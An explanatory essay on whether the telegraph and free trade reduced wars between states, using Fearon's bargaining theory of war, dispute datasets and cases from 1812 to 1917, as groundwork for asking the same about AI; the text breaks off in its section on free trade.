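# Did earlier information technologies reduce conflict between states, and what does the record say about AI?

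## How a technology could prevent a war, and how one would know

Since the 1840s, people have predicted that new ways of communicating and trading would bring peace between nations. They said this about the telegraph and free trade, and later about radio and the internet. Some now say it about artificial intelligence (AI), which they expect either to create so much wealth that great powers have less to fight over or to make diplomacy work better. There is evidence on whether the earlier technologies reduced conflict between states, but it is hard to interpret without a clear definition of "conflict" and some explanation of why states fight.

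### What counts as conflict between states

Much of the statistical evidence comes from the Correlates of War Project, an academic project that lists and classifies wars since 1816. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines an interstate war as sustained combat between the regular armed forces of recognised states that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths. A state counts as a participant if it loses 100 troops or sends 1,000 into active combat. The requirement that combat be sustained excludes massacres of disarmed prisoners. The project has separate categories for colonial wars and for civil wars, in which a government fights a group inside its own borders. A finding about civil war does not automatically apply to interstate war, because the parties and the means of holding them to a deal are different.

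Wars between states are rare, which makes them hard to study statistically, so researchers often study a wider class of events. A militarized interstate dispute, or MID, is a case in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, short of war. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers such cases from 1816 to 2014. Most studies then break the disputes down by dyad, or pair of states. Giving each opposing pair its own entry turns roughly 300 disputes between 1993 and 2001 into more than 500 entries.

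Disputes also fall into two types, which Gibler and Miller (2023) noticed over a decade of reviewing the data. Most are actions by one state against another's regular forces or territory. Others count as disputes because a government protested, and Gibler and Miller put these in a separate dataset. A technology could therefore lower the number of disputes without affecting the kind that grows into war.

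### War as failed bargaining

Formal research on war mostly treats it as a breakdown in bargaining. James Fearon gave the standard statement of this view in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both governments know before a war starts that it will destroy lives and property, so Fearon asks why they do not agree in advance on roughly what the war would decide and avoid the destruction. Ambition does not explain their failure to agree, because an ambitious state would also rather have its gains without the losses. The lack of a world government does not explain it either, unless someone can show how that lack stops two states from making such a deal.

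Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as a province and its revenue. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, A wins with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 50 to A (0.6 × 100 − 10) and 30 to B (0.4 × 100 − 10). The total is 80 rather than 100 because the war destroys 20. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 therefore leaves both sides better off than fighting, and this set of splits is called the bargaining range. If the whole prize counts as 1, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *a* and *b* are the two sides' costs. These costs are relative to how much each side values the prize, so a state that cares little about the province has a high cost of war even if it expects few casualties.

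The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that leaders do not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure half, and that the prize can be divided. Fearon doubts that the last assumption fails very often, because states can pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further, arguing that even when the prize can't be divided, a lottery that gives it to A with probability 0.6 is better than war. The odds are the same, but the 20 is not lost to fighting. The obstacle is enforcement, because the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand over the prize.

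One reason states miss the range is that they disagree about who would win. If B believes that A's chance of winning is only 0.3, B values war at 60 (0.7 × 100 − 10) and will concede at most 40. A still wants at least 50, so no split satisfies both. On Fearon's strict view of rationality, two governments with the same facts should estimate the same odds, so the disagreement must come from private information, something that one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not.

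His example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff gave his own side even odds, provided it attacked at once. He had better grounds for his estimate, because Japan had far superior intelligence on Russian forces in the region and few foreigners knew how much the Japanese army had improved. Japan would have compromised over Korea and Manchuria, but it could not persuade the Russians that they were overconfident. They had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the war plan to them would have ruined it.

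War can also come when both sides agree on the odds, if one side does not know how much the other minds fighting. In this example, A's chance of winning is still 0.6, but A knows only that there is a three-in-four chance that war would cost B 30 and a one-in-four chance that it would cost B 10. B would let A have up to 90 to avoid the costlier war, but only up to 70 to avoid the other. If A demands 70, B will accept either way. If A demands 90, it has a three-in-four chance of getting 90 and a one-in-four chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 80. Since 80 is more than 70, A demands 90 and accepts a one-in-four chance of a war that neither side wanted.

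### Why rivals learn little by talking

A could try to solve this by asking, and every communication technology since the telegraph has made asking faster.

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for statements that carry no penalty, true or false. If A would demand 70 from a B that vows to fight and 90 from a B that admits it would rather not, every B will vow to fight, whatever the truth. A knows this, learns nothing from the vow, and goes back to demanding 90. Fearon proves a version of this for his model: as long as A does not choose at random among demands, an opening announcement by B changes neither A's demand nor the overall risk of war. The proof does not depend on how quickly or clearly the announcement arrives, since A has good reason to ignore it either way.

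He finds the pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect in Berlin. The German foreign secretary had told his ambassador in London on 18 July to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking the British directly what they would do, because that would have revealed how far Germany supported Austria.

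A rival may believe a costly signal, which is an act that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad and making public threats that would embarrass a leader who backed down. Fearon's later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), divides such signals into two kinds. Leaders can sink costs, by spending money on mobilisation whatever happens next, or tie their hands, by arranging to suffer at home if the threat proves empty. The idea of tying one's hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. *Introduction* (Reiter 2025) traces his work in the 1950s as an answer to the American problem of making distant security promises believable. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, though this creates a greater risk of war at the outset. Branislav Slantchev objects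 that military moves do both things at once, so the division understates the value of mobilisation as a signal. On either view, the acts that convey resolve most reliably tend to be dangerous or expensive, and a cheaper way of sending messages does not change that.

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) applied statistical learning methods to more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 to see what changed the White House's estimates of Soviet resolve. Material actions had a larger effect than public or private statements, as the models predict. But private statements had a larger effect than public ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if statements were credible only when a domestic audience would punish leaders for backing down. Katagiri and Min attribute this to public statements being noisier. The study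 covers only one crisis as seen from one capital, but it uses far more evidence than the usual handful of quoted telegrams.

Theorists have also qualified the result. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gave the threatened state more options than standing firm or backing down: it can arm, find allies or strike first. Hostile words then have consequences for the speaker, so even cheap talk can change what a rival believes. But in one outcome of the same model, a resolved state keeps quiet about its intentions even though revealing them would avoid a war. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, found that in many situations talking before they act does not enable two wary countries to cooperate. Talk should help most where the two sides want the same thing and fear only a misunderstanding, for instance where neither would attack unless it expected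 the other to. Fearon thinks communication would easily solve such cases, but doubts that they account for many wars.

### Deals that both sides want and neither can trust

The other reason for missing the range does not depend on secrets. Suppose a prize is worth 100 in each of four periods. A war now would cost each side 10 and settle who holds the prize in all four. A's chance of winning is 0.6 today and will be 0.9 from the second period on, and both governments know this.

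If B fights now, it can expect 150 (0.4 × 400 − 10). If it waits, it can get at most the whole 100 in the first period. After that, A is strong and will leave B only the 20 it could win by fighting then (0.1 × 300 − 10). Waiting brings at most 120, so B attacks.

Yet both would prefer a 60–40 split in every period, which gives A 240 and B 160, to a war, which gives them 230 and 150. But in the second period, the deal promises A 180 over the remaining time, while a war would bring it 260 (0.9 × 300 − 10). A will then break the deal, B can foresee this, and no one can hold A to its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. More goodwill from A would hardly help. If A promised to keep only the 260 it could take by force and leave B the other 40, B would get at most 140 in total, even with all 100 from the first period, which is still less than the 150 it would get from war.

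Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can secure by force rises, from one period to the next, by more than the surplus that peace would save. Here A's figure rises by 30, from 230 to 260, and the surplus is 20. Because the condition compares a single period's shift with the surplus, pace matters as much as size, and a gradual change of the same total may pass without war. Fearon adds that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is strong, even if it expects no later attack. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russian growth, and Fearon judges that it made them more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause it.

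Military technology can create a commitment problem even without a long-term shift in power. In the earlier example of a single prize of 100, suppose that striking first raises either side's chance of winning by 0.15. If A attacks, it wins with probability 0.75 and expects 65. If B attacks, A's chance of winning is only 0.45, so B will let A have at most 55 in peace. No split keeps both sides from attacking, although many splits would leave both better off than a war. Fearon thinks that real first-strike advantages are seldom this large, and that they more often narrow the range of splits both sides would accept and make every other obstacle to agreement worse.

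### Four routes to peace, and how each reverses

Private information and the absence of a world police force are permanent features of international politics. Fearon concedes that permanent features cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. To prevent a war, a technology has to change some part of the bargain between states, and it might do so in four ways.

A technology could reveal information. A photograph of a missile site does not depend on the rival's honesty, so it avoids the problem of cheap talk, and in the first example anything that raised B's estimate from 0.3 to 0.6 would reopen the bargaining range. But information can make war more likely when only one side has it, as Japan did in 1904, or when knowing where the rival's weapons are makes a first strike more tempting. It can also show that no acceptable settlement exists. Powell recalls that Britain and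 France made ever larger concessions through the 1930s while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. By 1939 Britain was much surer, and war came closer because it had learned that it was unwilling to concede enough to satisfy him. Powell argues more broadly that purely informational models cannot account for this history, because in them two fully informed states never fight.

A second way to prevent war is to raise its cost, which is the usual argument for trade and investment across borders. If war cost each side 30 instead of 10, the range of acceptable settlements in the first example would widen from 50–70 to 30–90. If only B's cost rose, the range would become 50–90. All the added settlements would be worse for B, so A would have reason to demand more and guess how much B will concede. Economic dependence can even become a reason to fight. Fearon reads the 1991 war over Kuwait as an effort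 to stop Iraq from becoming an oil power with bargaining leverage over the United States. Some technologies also lower the cost of attacking, which narrows the range.

Most of the prophets expected technology to prevent war by changing attitudes. The model leaves this out because it assumes calm and united governments, though Fearon does not dismiss it. Leaders may come to believe nationalist talk about the courage of their own soldiers, and the two sides would then disagree about their odds of winning, just as they do when each has private information. He also notes that rulers in the seventeenth century traded provinces more easily than later leaders could, partly because nationalism had made compromise politically harder at home. Contact between peoples might make it easier. But newspapers and radio can spread contempt for foreigners as well as sympathy, and governments have usually had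 some influence over which they spread.

The last route is to make promises enforceable. States have long used international institutions for this. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, names creating commitments as one of the major ways institutions might influence states, alongside their use as costly signals. Some writers now propose using AI systems to enforce agreements. Monitoring alone would not be enough. In the four-period example, everyone would see A break the deal, but B would be no better off for seeing it. A device that did bind states would bind them to their threats as well as their promises, and Fearon's result on tied hands suggests that this can raise the risk of war. If one side controlled the device, it would also gain power over the other, and a technology that makes one state much stronger within a few years creates the same problem that an enforcer is supposed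 to solve.

Since every route can run backwards, theory alone cannot say whether a given technology made war more or less likely.

### What a fair test needs

Testing a prediction that a technology would prevent war requires comparing what states did with what the same states would have done without it. The outbreak of war in 1914, after the telegraph had spread, does not show that the telegraph failed, just as a quiet decade would not show that it worked. The comparison is especially hard to make from a single crisis. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining one particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. A technology could halve the chance of war in a crisis, and war could still break out.

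Single cases are better at showing whether a mechanism was at work, because one can look in the archives for a message that changed somebody's estimate. Fearon did this for his own theory. If private information about military strength often caused wars, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should have concluded that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this, which was uncomfortable for his theory, although leaders revised their view of an opponent's resolve all the time.

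A long peace between two countries is also weak evidence that a technology prevented war. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, measured 2,369 gaps between the end of one conflict and the start of the next in the same pair of states. From about 250 days up to about 55 years, the gaps followed a power law, meaning that short gaps were common, very long ones were rare but did occur, and no length was typical. Ten years of peace after two countries lay a cable between them is therefore well within the normal range.

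Larger samples reduce the role of chance but introduce a selection problem, because states that connect already differ from states that do not. Friendly governments sign trade treaties and link their networks, so they might have stayed at peace without the link. The bias can also run the other way. Governments set up crisis hotlines with rivals they fear, so a naive comparison would make hotlines look like a cause of crises. Comparing each pair of states before and after they connected removes the effect of anything constant about the pair, but not the effects of other things that changed in the same years. A better method is to study pairs that became connected for reasons unrelated to their politics, such as the shape of the sea bed or a fall in freight costs, but there are few such pairs.

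The outcome has to be something that happens between states. Warmer opinion of foreigners is at best a step toward it, and a drop in civil violence reflects bargaining within a state. The choice of measure can also decide the answer. There have been few wars since 1816 and their trend is disputed, so most statistical work counts disputes instead. But wars and disputes don't necessarily rise and fall together. Governments that trust a hotline to stop a skirmish from spreading may risk more skirmishes. New media also affect the record. When reporters can file from a remote border within the hour, more small incidents reach the sources researchers use, and the count of disputes can rise even if the two armies behave as before.

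## The telegraph and diplomacy, 1844 to 1918

Before the electric telegraph, most diplomatic messages travelled no faster than the person carrying them. The telegraph sent coded pulses of current along a wire. Samuel Morse opened the first American line, from Washington to Baltimore, in 1844. Prussia and Austria agreed to join their networks in 1849, and a cable under the Channel linked Britain with France in 1851.

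### What people promised in 1858

In August 1858 two ships finished laying a cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. The company's directors in England sent their American colleagues a telegram wishing "on earth peace, good will towards men". The message was 31 words long, including names, and took 35 minutes to send, according to a company letter in *The Atlantic Telegraph*. The Orkney News' *Europe and America are united by Telegraph* (2026) reports that Queen Victoria's greeting to President James Buchanan took 16 hours, while a letter by ship took at least ten days.

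In his reply, which The Spectator printed that month, Buchanan hoped the telegraph would prove "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship between the kindred nations". He also asked whether all Christian nations would declare it "for ever neutral" and let its messages pass even in wartime. One enthusiast, quoted in The Globalist, thought old hostilities could not continue once there was an instrument "for the exchange of thought between all the nations of the earth".

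Some hoped that daily contact would rid peoples of their prejudices. Cyrus Field, the American businessman behind the cable, later argued more narrowly that governments able to ask each other what had happened would not fight over a misunderstanding. Diplomatic records are a better test of Field's argument than of the broader hope.

The cable lasted from 5 August to 1 September. "Messages Under the Sea", an 1861 article in *Once a Week*, describes signals so feeble that operators mostly exchanged single letters and words. On the cable's last full day of work, the British government sent two messages that stopped two regiments in Canada from sailing for India, saving at least £40,000.

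Governments never accepted Buchanan's proposal. An 1884 convention protected undersea cables in peacetime but expressly left states at war free to do as they liked. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, Britain closed the Hong Kong end of Spain's only cable to the Philippines at American request, according to Cho (2023), in *Nexus between Inter-state Communication Networks and International Conflicts*. Britain cut Germany's Atlantic cables within hours of entering the First World War.

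### What the telegraph changed in a foreign ministry

A lasting Atlantic cable opened in July 1866. According to John Osborne, the president's reply to the Queen that summer took 69 minutes to reach her from Newfoundland. Land lines also became faster. Cho notes that a telegram from Calcutta to Karachi took 18 hours in 1867 and one hour in 1877.

For some years the price kept governments from using this speed freely. *Seward's Other Folly*, a history from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, gives the opening rate as $100 for up to twenty words, and double that for messages in code. The company halved its prices that November. Later that month William Seward, the American secretary of state, sent the first coded American diplomatic dispatch across the Atlantic, which was expensive even at the reduced rate.

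The dispatch concerned Mexico, where France had installed an Austrian archduke as emperor and kept 28,000 troops. Napoleon III had agreed to withdraw them in three stages, beginning in November 1866. On 8 November the American minister in Paris, John Bigelow, reported that Napoleon would now keep them all there until spring and then withdraw them together. Seward received this only on 22 November and drafted a protest of 780 words. His clerks used a code dating from 1803, which turned the protest into 1,237 groups of figures and 88 symbols. Cable rules required operators to send each number in words as well as figures, so the company counted 3,722 words and charged $19,540.50, about $25 for each word Seward had written. The State Department's cable bill for the month roughly equaled the president's annual salary, and Seward refused to pay it.

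Seward's message to Paris arrived with more than 35 errors, and the last part did not arrive until 27 November, four days after he wrote it. To save money, he ordered a new code made of short groups of letters. Telegraph clerks ran the groups together, and the State Department received one message from Vienna that it never managed to decode.

Bigelow thought Seward had written the dispatch "more for the edification of Congress than for mine". Seward soon gave the full text to a Senate committee, and the *New York Herald* printed it. Newspapers at home could now print a telegram to a rival government within days, which gave ministers a reason to write for voters. Napoleon had already told his commanders in January to prepare to evacuate Mexico, and Bigelow believed the French were more anxious to leave than any American was to see them go. A State Department clerk nevertheless claimed later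 that the dispatch had made them leave.

The episode also shows that an envoy could still use his own judgement in the telegraph era, rather than simply deliver messages. Seward expected Bigelow to read the dispatch aloud to the emperor, but Bigelow sent the foreign minister a calm note of inquiry instead. David Nickles's *Under the Wire* (2003), a study of the telegraph's effect on diplomacy, concludes that the telegraph did, however, help to centralise foreign ministries.

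Napoleon told Bigelow that the new cable made misunderstandings less likely, though he had not used it to tell Washington about his change of plan. The Americans learned more from an intercepted order. Charles Keefer, a telegraph clerk in New Orleans, copied French telegrams on their way to Mexico, including one of 10 January 1867 that told the French general there not to delay the departure of the troops. Keefer passed it to Seward the next day. An order to one's own general is better evidence than a promise to a rival, because a false order would disrupt one's own army. This order was still imperfect evidence, because Napoleon had sent it uncoded and had told Bigelow that he sent an earlier order uncoded to quiet rumours. The last French troops left in March.

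That same month the cable sped up Russia's sale of Alaska to the United States. Russia's minister in Washington telegraphed the proposed terms on 25 March, his government asked for another $200,000, and both sides signed at four in the morning on 30 March. The exchange would have taken weeks by sea. But the two governments were not close to war over Alaska, and they would probably have reached a deal without the telegraph.

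### Two crises without a cable

People who believed the telegraph could prevent wars often pointed to the War of 1812. Britain, then fighting France, had restricted neutral trade, which was a main American grievance. The British government announced on 16 June 1812 that it would lift the restrictions. Congress declared war on 18 June, weeks before any ship could bring the news. Congress might well have waited if a transatlantic cable had carried the announcement.

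Even if the news had arrived in time, the War of 1812 might still have come later. When the news reached President Madison that summer, he rejected a local armistice and kept fighting over impressment, the British practice of taking sailors off American ships. His refusal is an imperfect test, because stopping a war is harder than not starting one. Slow mail certainly prolonged the killing, because the armies fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Belgium. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Under the Wire* (2003), Nickles contrasts 1812 with the telegraph era and finds that the new technology did not always take away the independence of diplomats abroad.

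The Trent affair is harder to reconcile with the view that faster communication reduces conflict. On 8 November 1861, during the American Civil War, a Union warship stopped the British mail ship *Trent* near Cuba and seized two Confederate envoys. American Heritage's *1861 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago* (1986) describes the warship firing twice across the *Trent*'s bow. The Atlantic cable had not worked for three years, and the news reached London on 27 November. The British government sent a demand for the prisoners' release three days later, after Prince Albert had softened the draft. The British minister in Washington formally presented it on 23 December and allowed seven days for an answer. Secretary of State Seward agreed on 26 December to release them.

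Field argued, with some justification, that a few telegrams would have settled everything in November. The American captain had acted without orders, and Seward wrote to London on 30 November to say so, but the British foreign secretary did not hear this until 19 December. Britain prepared for war in those weeks, and Field reckoned that it spent more than a new cable would have cost.

But the delay also gave tempers time to cool. In late November Northern newspapers were celebrating the seizure, and the House of Representatives soon voted to thank the captain. If a British demand had arrived by telegraph that week, Lincoln would have been under pressure to give way in front of a cheering public. By Christmas the excitement had faded, and Britain had sent some 11,000 troops toward Canada, which showed its resolve more convincingly than a note could. This fits Nickles's broader argument that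 faster disputes encouraged statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed toward war when a crisis ran its course quickly. The Trent affair cannot prove that argument, since nobody knows what Lincoln would have done with a cable, but it suggests that sending facts quickly and sending demands quickly can have opposite effects.

### The Ems dispatch of 1870

In July 1870 a relative of King Wilhelm of Prussia withdrew as a candidate for the Spanish throne after French protests. The French government wanted more, so on 13 July its ambassador approached the king at the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise never to support such a candidacy again. Wilhelm refused politely and later sent word that he had nothing further to say. An official telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, in Berlin and gave him permission to publish it.

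Bismarck shortened the text without inventing anything, but his cuts turned a refusal followed by a courteous message into a flat dismissal. He gave it to the press that evening and telegraphed it to Prussian missions across Europe. Parisians read it on 14 July, and crowds called for war. France declared war on 19 July.

Bismarck could have edited a letter sent by post, but the telegraph got his version of the Ems dispatch to the newspapers before the French cabinet had a full report from its own ambassador, so ministers had to decide while the public was already angry. But the French foreign minister had been willing to risk war before Ems, and he demanded a permanent guarantee after he had won the original dispute. Bismarck wanted a quarrel, and the telegraph gave him a quick way to provoke a war.

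### Fashoda in 1898

The telegraph played some part in the peaceful settlement of the dispute over Fashoda, a ruined fort on the upper Nile. A small French expedition under Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand had taken two years to march there from the Atlantic coast. General Kitchener reached the fort with a much larger Anglo-Egyptian force on 19 September 1898. The two officers agreed to leave the dispute to their governments, which they could do partly because Kitchener could get a message to London within days.

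Marchand had no telegraph line of his own, so Paris had to ask the British to forward its messages to him. London first learned of his situation from Kitchener, who exaggerated how desperate it was. France gave way in early November because its navy was much weaker, Britain had readied its fleet, and the Dreyfus affair was dividing the French. The telegraph made it easier for the governments to take charge of a local confrontation, and controlling the line gave Britain an advantage, but the balance of force decided what they agreed.

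### July 1914, telegram by telegram

The most serious criticism of the telegraph concerns the five weeks after a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia. Germany backed Austria-Hungary, while Russia, which was allied with France, backed Serbia.

The July Crisis of 1914 began slowly. On 30 June the German ambassador in Vienna reported that he was advising the Austrians against hasty steps. *Kaiser Wilhelm on Austria's Ultimatum, July 1914* reproduces this correspondence with the Kaiser's marginal notes. Wilhelm asked who had authorised the ambassador to give such advice, and wrote "now or never" beside a passage on settling accounts with the Serbs. In this case, closer control from the capital led the ambassador to stop urging restraint.

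According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, Austrian ministers agreed on an ultimatum to Serbia on 7 July and had it essentially ready by the 12th. They held it back because the French president was about to visit St Petersburg, where he and the Tsar could have planned a joint response. They delivered it on 23 July, as he was leaving by sea, and gave Serbia 48 hours to reply.

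Serbia answered on 25 July, minutes before the deadline, and accepted nearly everything, but Austria broke off relations. That day Russia decided on early measures toward a partial mobilisation, and these began on the 26th. LibreTexts' *The July Crisis* notes that Russian leaders insisted the measures did not make war unavoidable. But the German embassy telegraphed that Russian troops had abandoned their summer manoeuvres and returned to garrison, and Berlin interpreted the measures differently. According to the Open University's timeline, Britain proposed a mediation conference, which Berlin and Vienna ignored.

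In Vienna, the foreign minister feared that Serbia's mild answer would give mediators an opening, and he urged Emperor Franz Joseph to declare war before they could act. But the Austrians delayed the mobilisation alert from Sunday to Monday, 27 July, because many regional post offices were only partly staffed. On 28 July Austria declared war on Serbia by telegram. That morning the Kaiser had read Serbia's answer, by then three days old, and decided that it removed every reason for war. He proposed that Austria occupy only Belgrade and then negotiate. His chancellor sent Vienna a weakened version of the proposal late that evening.

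Wilhelm and Tsar Nicholas II, who were cousins, began to telegraph each other in English in the early hours of 29 July. Their first messages crossed. Nicholas begged for help in avoiding "such a calamity as a European war", and Wilhelm wrote that he was exerting his "utmost influence" on Austria. But at 8.20 that evening Nicholas complained that the German ambassador had just delivered an official warning "in a very different tone" from Wilhelm's telegram, and suggested sending the dispute to the international court at The Hague. Historia's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams* reprints the full exchange.

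One telegram from Wilhelm did delay Russia's general mobilisation, but by less than a day. Nicholas had approved the mobilisation on 29 July, and officers were waiting at the St Petersburg telegraph office to send the orders. After Wilhelm's message arrived that evening, he cancelled it and allowed only a partial mobilisation against Austria. At 1.20 a.m. on the 30th, he telegraphed Wilhelm to reassure him that the measures now in force dated from five days earlier and were purely defensive. Wilhelm took this as an admission that Russia had been mobilising secretly while asking him to mediate, and said he could not go on mediating. That afternoon the Tsar's ministers and generals persuaded him to restore the general mobilisation.

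On the night of 31 July, Germany demanded that Russia stop mobilising within twelve hours. By then, according to *This Day In History*, Franz Joseph had rejected the Kaiser's mediation offer as too late. The deadline passed, and on 1 August Germany mobilised and declared war on Russia. In a telegram that afternoon, the German ambassador in London wrongly suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war. The Kaiser told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke protested that nobody could improvise such a deployment. Late that night King George V corrected the mistake by telegram, and the advance in the west went ahead.

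### Whether speed was to blame

The case against the telegraph's speed rests on the last week before war in 1914. Ministers had only hours to read contradictory messages, and they set one another deadlines too short to have been set by post. Warnings and reassurances overlapped, as in the telegrams between Kaiser Wilhelm and the Tsar. Nickles's argument that quick exchanges favour emotional decisions applies to Wilhelm, who swung between wanting war and wanting mediation within days.

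A second view holds that alliances and mobilisation timetables mattered more than the messages. History News Network's *How Nicky and Willy could have prevented World War I* (2014) adopts Henry Kissinger's phrase "doomsday machine" for these arrangements, which overrode the two monarchs. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so each day of Russian mobilisation endangered its plan. This is close to the first-strike problem in bargaining theory, and friendlier telegrams could not solve it. But the telegraph still played a part, because general staffs used it to call up millions of men and run their trains on schedule. That is why Russian officers stood waiting in a telegraph office and a half-staffed postal service could delay the Austrians.

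Evidence that some statesmen wanted war is harder to reconcile with the view that fast communication caused it by accident. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, concludes that a European war was not inevitable, and that some statesmen sought mediation to the last while others worked for a local war and accepted the risk that it would spread. Vienna took more than two weeks to deliver its ultimatum after agreeing on it, so the 48-hour limit was a choice. Its ministers hurried afterwards because they wanted to be at war before anyone could mediate, and slower messages might even have helped them by delaying mediation.

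The great powers had the same telegraph network when they avoided war over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, and when their ambassadors met in London during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 and contained the fighting. Its speed alone therefore cannot explain why the 1914 crisis ended differently. The telegraph probably made the final days more confused and left less chance to recover from mistakes, but the decisions that made those days so dangerous came earlier, when governments had time to think.

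The telegraph also did not resolve the crisis by giving governments better information, as Field would have expected it to. The governments exchanged hundreds of messages, but each still had reason to hide how far it would go. France did try to show its intentions through action. Achieving the Dream notes that it held its troops ten kilometres behind the border, mainly to convince Britain that it would not start the fighting.

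### The Zimmermann telegram

After Britain cut Germany's cables, Germany had to send secret messages over lines that other states controlled. On 16 January 1917 its foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, telegraphed a proposal for Mexico to ally with Germany if the United States entered the war, and to recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. He sent it via Washington on an American diplomatic line that President Woodrow Wilson had let the Germans use to help peace talks. The line ran through London, where British codebreakers read the message.

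Britain gave the text of the Zimmermann telegram to Wilson in late February, and American newspapers printed it on 1 March. Many readers suspected a forgery until Zimmermann confirmed that he had sent it. The United States declared war on 6 April. The Western Front Association's *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2013), a review of historian Thomas Boghardt's book, calls the telegram a trigger for American entry but not its cause. Germany had resumed unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February, and its submarines were sinking American ships.

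Interception had given Seward evidence that France was leaving Mexico, which eased tensions. In 1917 it gave Wilson equally reliable evidence that Germany was planning for war with the United States. Both times the United States learned a rival's secret by intercepting telegrams, not because governments were talking more freely, and the effect depended on what the secret was.

### Did connected states have fewer disputes?

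One-Sun Cho's doctoral dissertation at Seoul National University, the source for the 1898 episode above, appears to contain the only statistical estimate of the telegraph's effect on conflict between states. Cho used maps, treaties and technical histories to date each state's telegraph links from 1849 to 1914, and combined these dates with the Correlates of War record of militarized interstate disputes. Cho also counted indirect links. Britain had a line to France from 1851 and France had one to Spain from 1854, so Britain and Spain count as connected from 1854.

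Cho compares disputes within pairs of states before and after their first telegraph connection, over periods of one to ten years on each side, with unconnected pairs as the comparison group. Because connected pairs differ from others, Cho uses matching, which gives more weight to unconnected cases that resemble the connected ones in distance, alliances, trade, exchange of diplomats, earlier disputes, decade and other factors. Cho then estimates how much connection changed a pair's chance of a dispute.

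For connected pairs in general, Cho's 95 per cent confidence interval for the telegraph's effect included zero in almost all ten periods. The estimates for a few periods suggested fewer disputes, but they depended on a handful of influential cases. Cho considers the estimates precise enough to suggest that the telegraph had no effect. The dissertation's abstract links the telegraph to more armed conflict, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

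Minor disputes that stopped short of a display of force became slightly more common about five years after telegraph connection. With outliers excluded, the estimated increase was a little over 2 per cent in the eighth to tenth years. Cho attributes the rise to rivals' inability to communicate credibly, but better reporting of small incidents could also explain it.

Disputes did increase between what Cho calls hubs and spokes. The hubs were Britain, the United States and Germany, which were central to the network and used it for military purposes. The spokes relied on the hubs' lines. The matched estimates show more disputes for spoke states from the third year after connection. Cho argues that hubs had more reason to fight because they could read a spoke's messages or cut them off, an advantage that political scientists now call weaponized interdependence. Britain owned about 330,000 of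 the world's 539,000 kilometres of undersea cable by 1913, and it both read and cut off German messages during the First World War.

Hubs were also expanding powers, which makes the effect of the cables hard to isolate. A British cable often arrived with British trade, warships and territorial claims, any of which could cause a dispute. Matching on trade and distance removes part of this problem, but it cannot account for a government's plans to expand, which are not in the data. In the unmatched data, disputes had mostly fallen for connected states in the hub analysis, but the matched estimate associated connection with more disputes. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the matching is right. Cho had no pairs of states that gained a cable for reasons unrelated to politics, which would have provided a check.

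Cho also reports that hubs won 102 of 127 wars, or 80 per cent. This is weak evidence for the effect of the telegraph, since Britain, Germany and the United States had large economies and strong forces and would have won many of those wars without it. The definition of a hub also biases the win rate upward, because it includes only states that used the network well in war. France had an extensive and busy network, but Cho excludes it because its army made limited use of the telegraph, and France lost to Prussia in 1870–71. The Correlates of War list has only a few dozen interstate wars for the whole period, so the 127 must include colonial campaigns or count some wars more than once.

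## Free trade and the outbreak of war in 1914

If faster communication increased trade, and trade made war more expensive, the telegraph could have helped to keep the peace even if diplomats' telegrams did not. The belief that trade brings peace is older than the telegraph. Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that "peace is the natural effect of trade" (quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*). He reasoned that two nations that trade depend on each other, because one needs to buy and the other to sell.

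### Cobden and Angell

Richard Cobden, a British cotton manufacturer and Member of Parliament, turned this idea into a political programme. He led the campaign against the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. In a speech in Manchester that January, he imagined the world a thousand years later and predicted that free trade would draw people together across race, creed and language, and that governments would lose their motive for keeping large empires, armies and navies. In 1860, while many in Britain feared a French invasion, he negotiated a treaty that cut duties between the two countries.

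Liberals expected trade to change who held power as well as what war would cost. According to the political scientist David Rowe, quoted in First Things' *Globalization and peace*, they hoped trade would create new classes with an interest in peace, spread values that made it harder for a state to raise and use an army, and give those values more weight by making societies more democratic.

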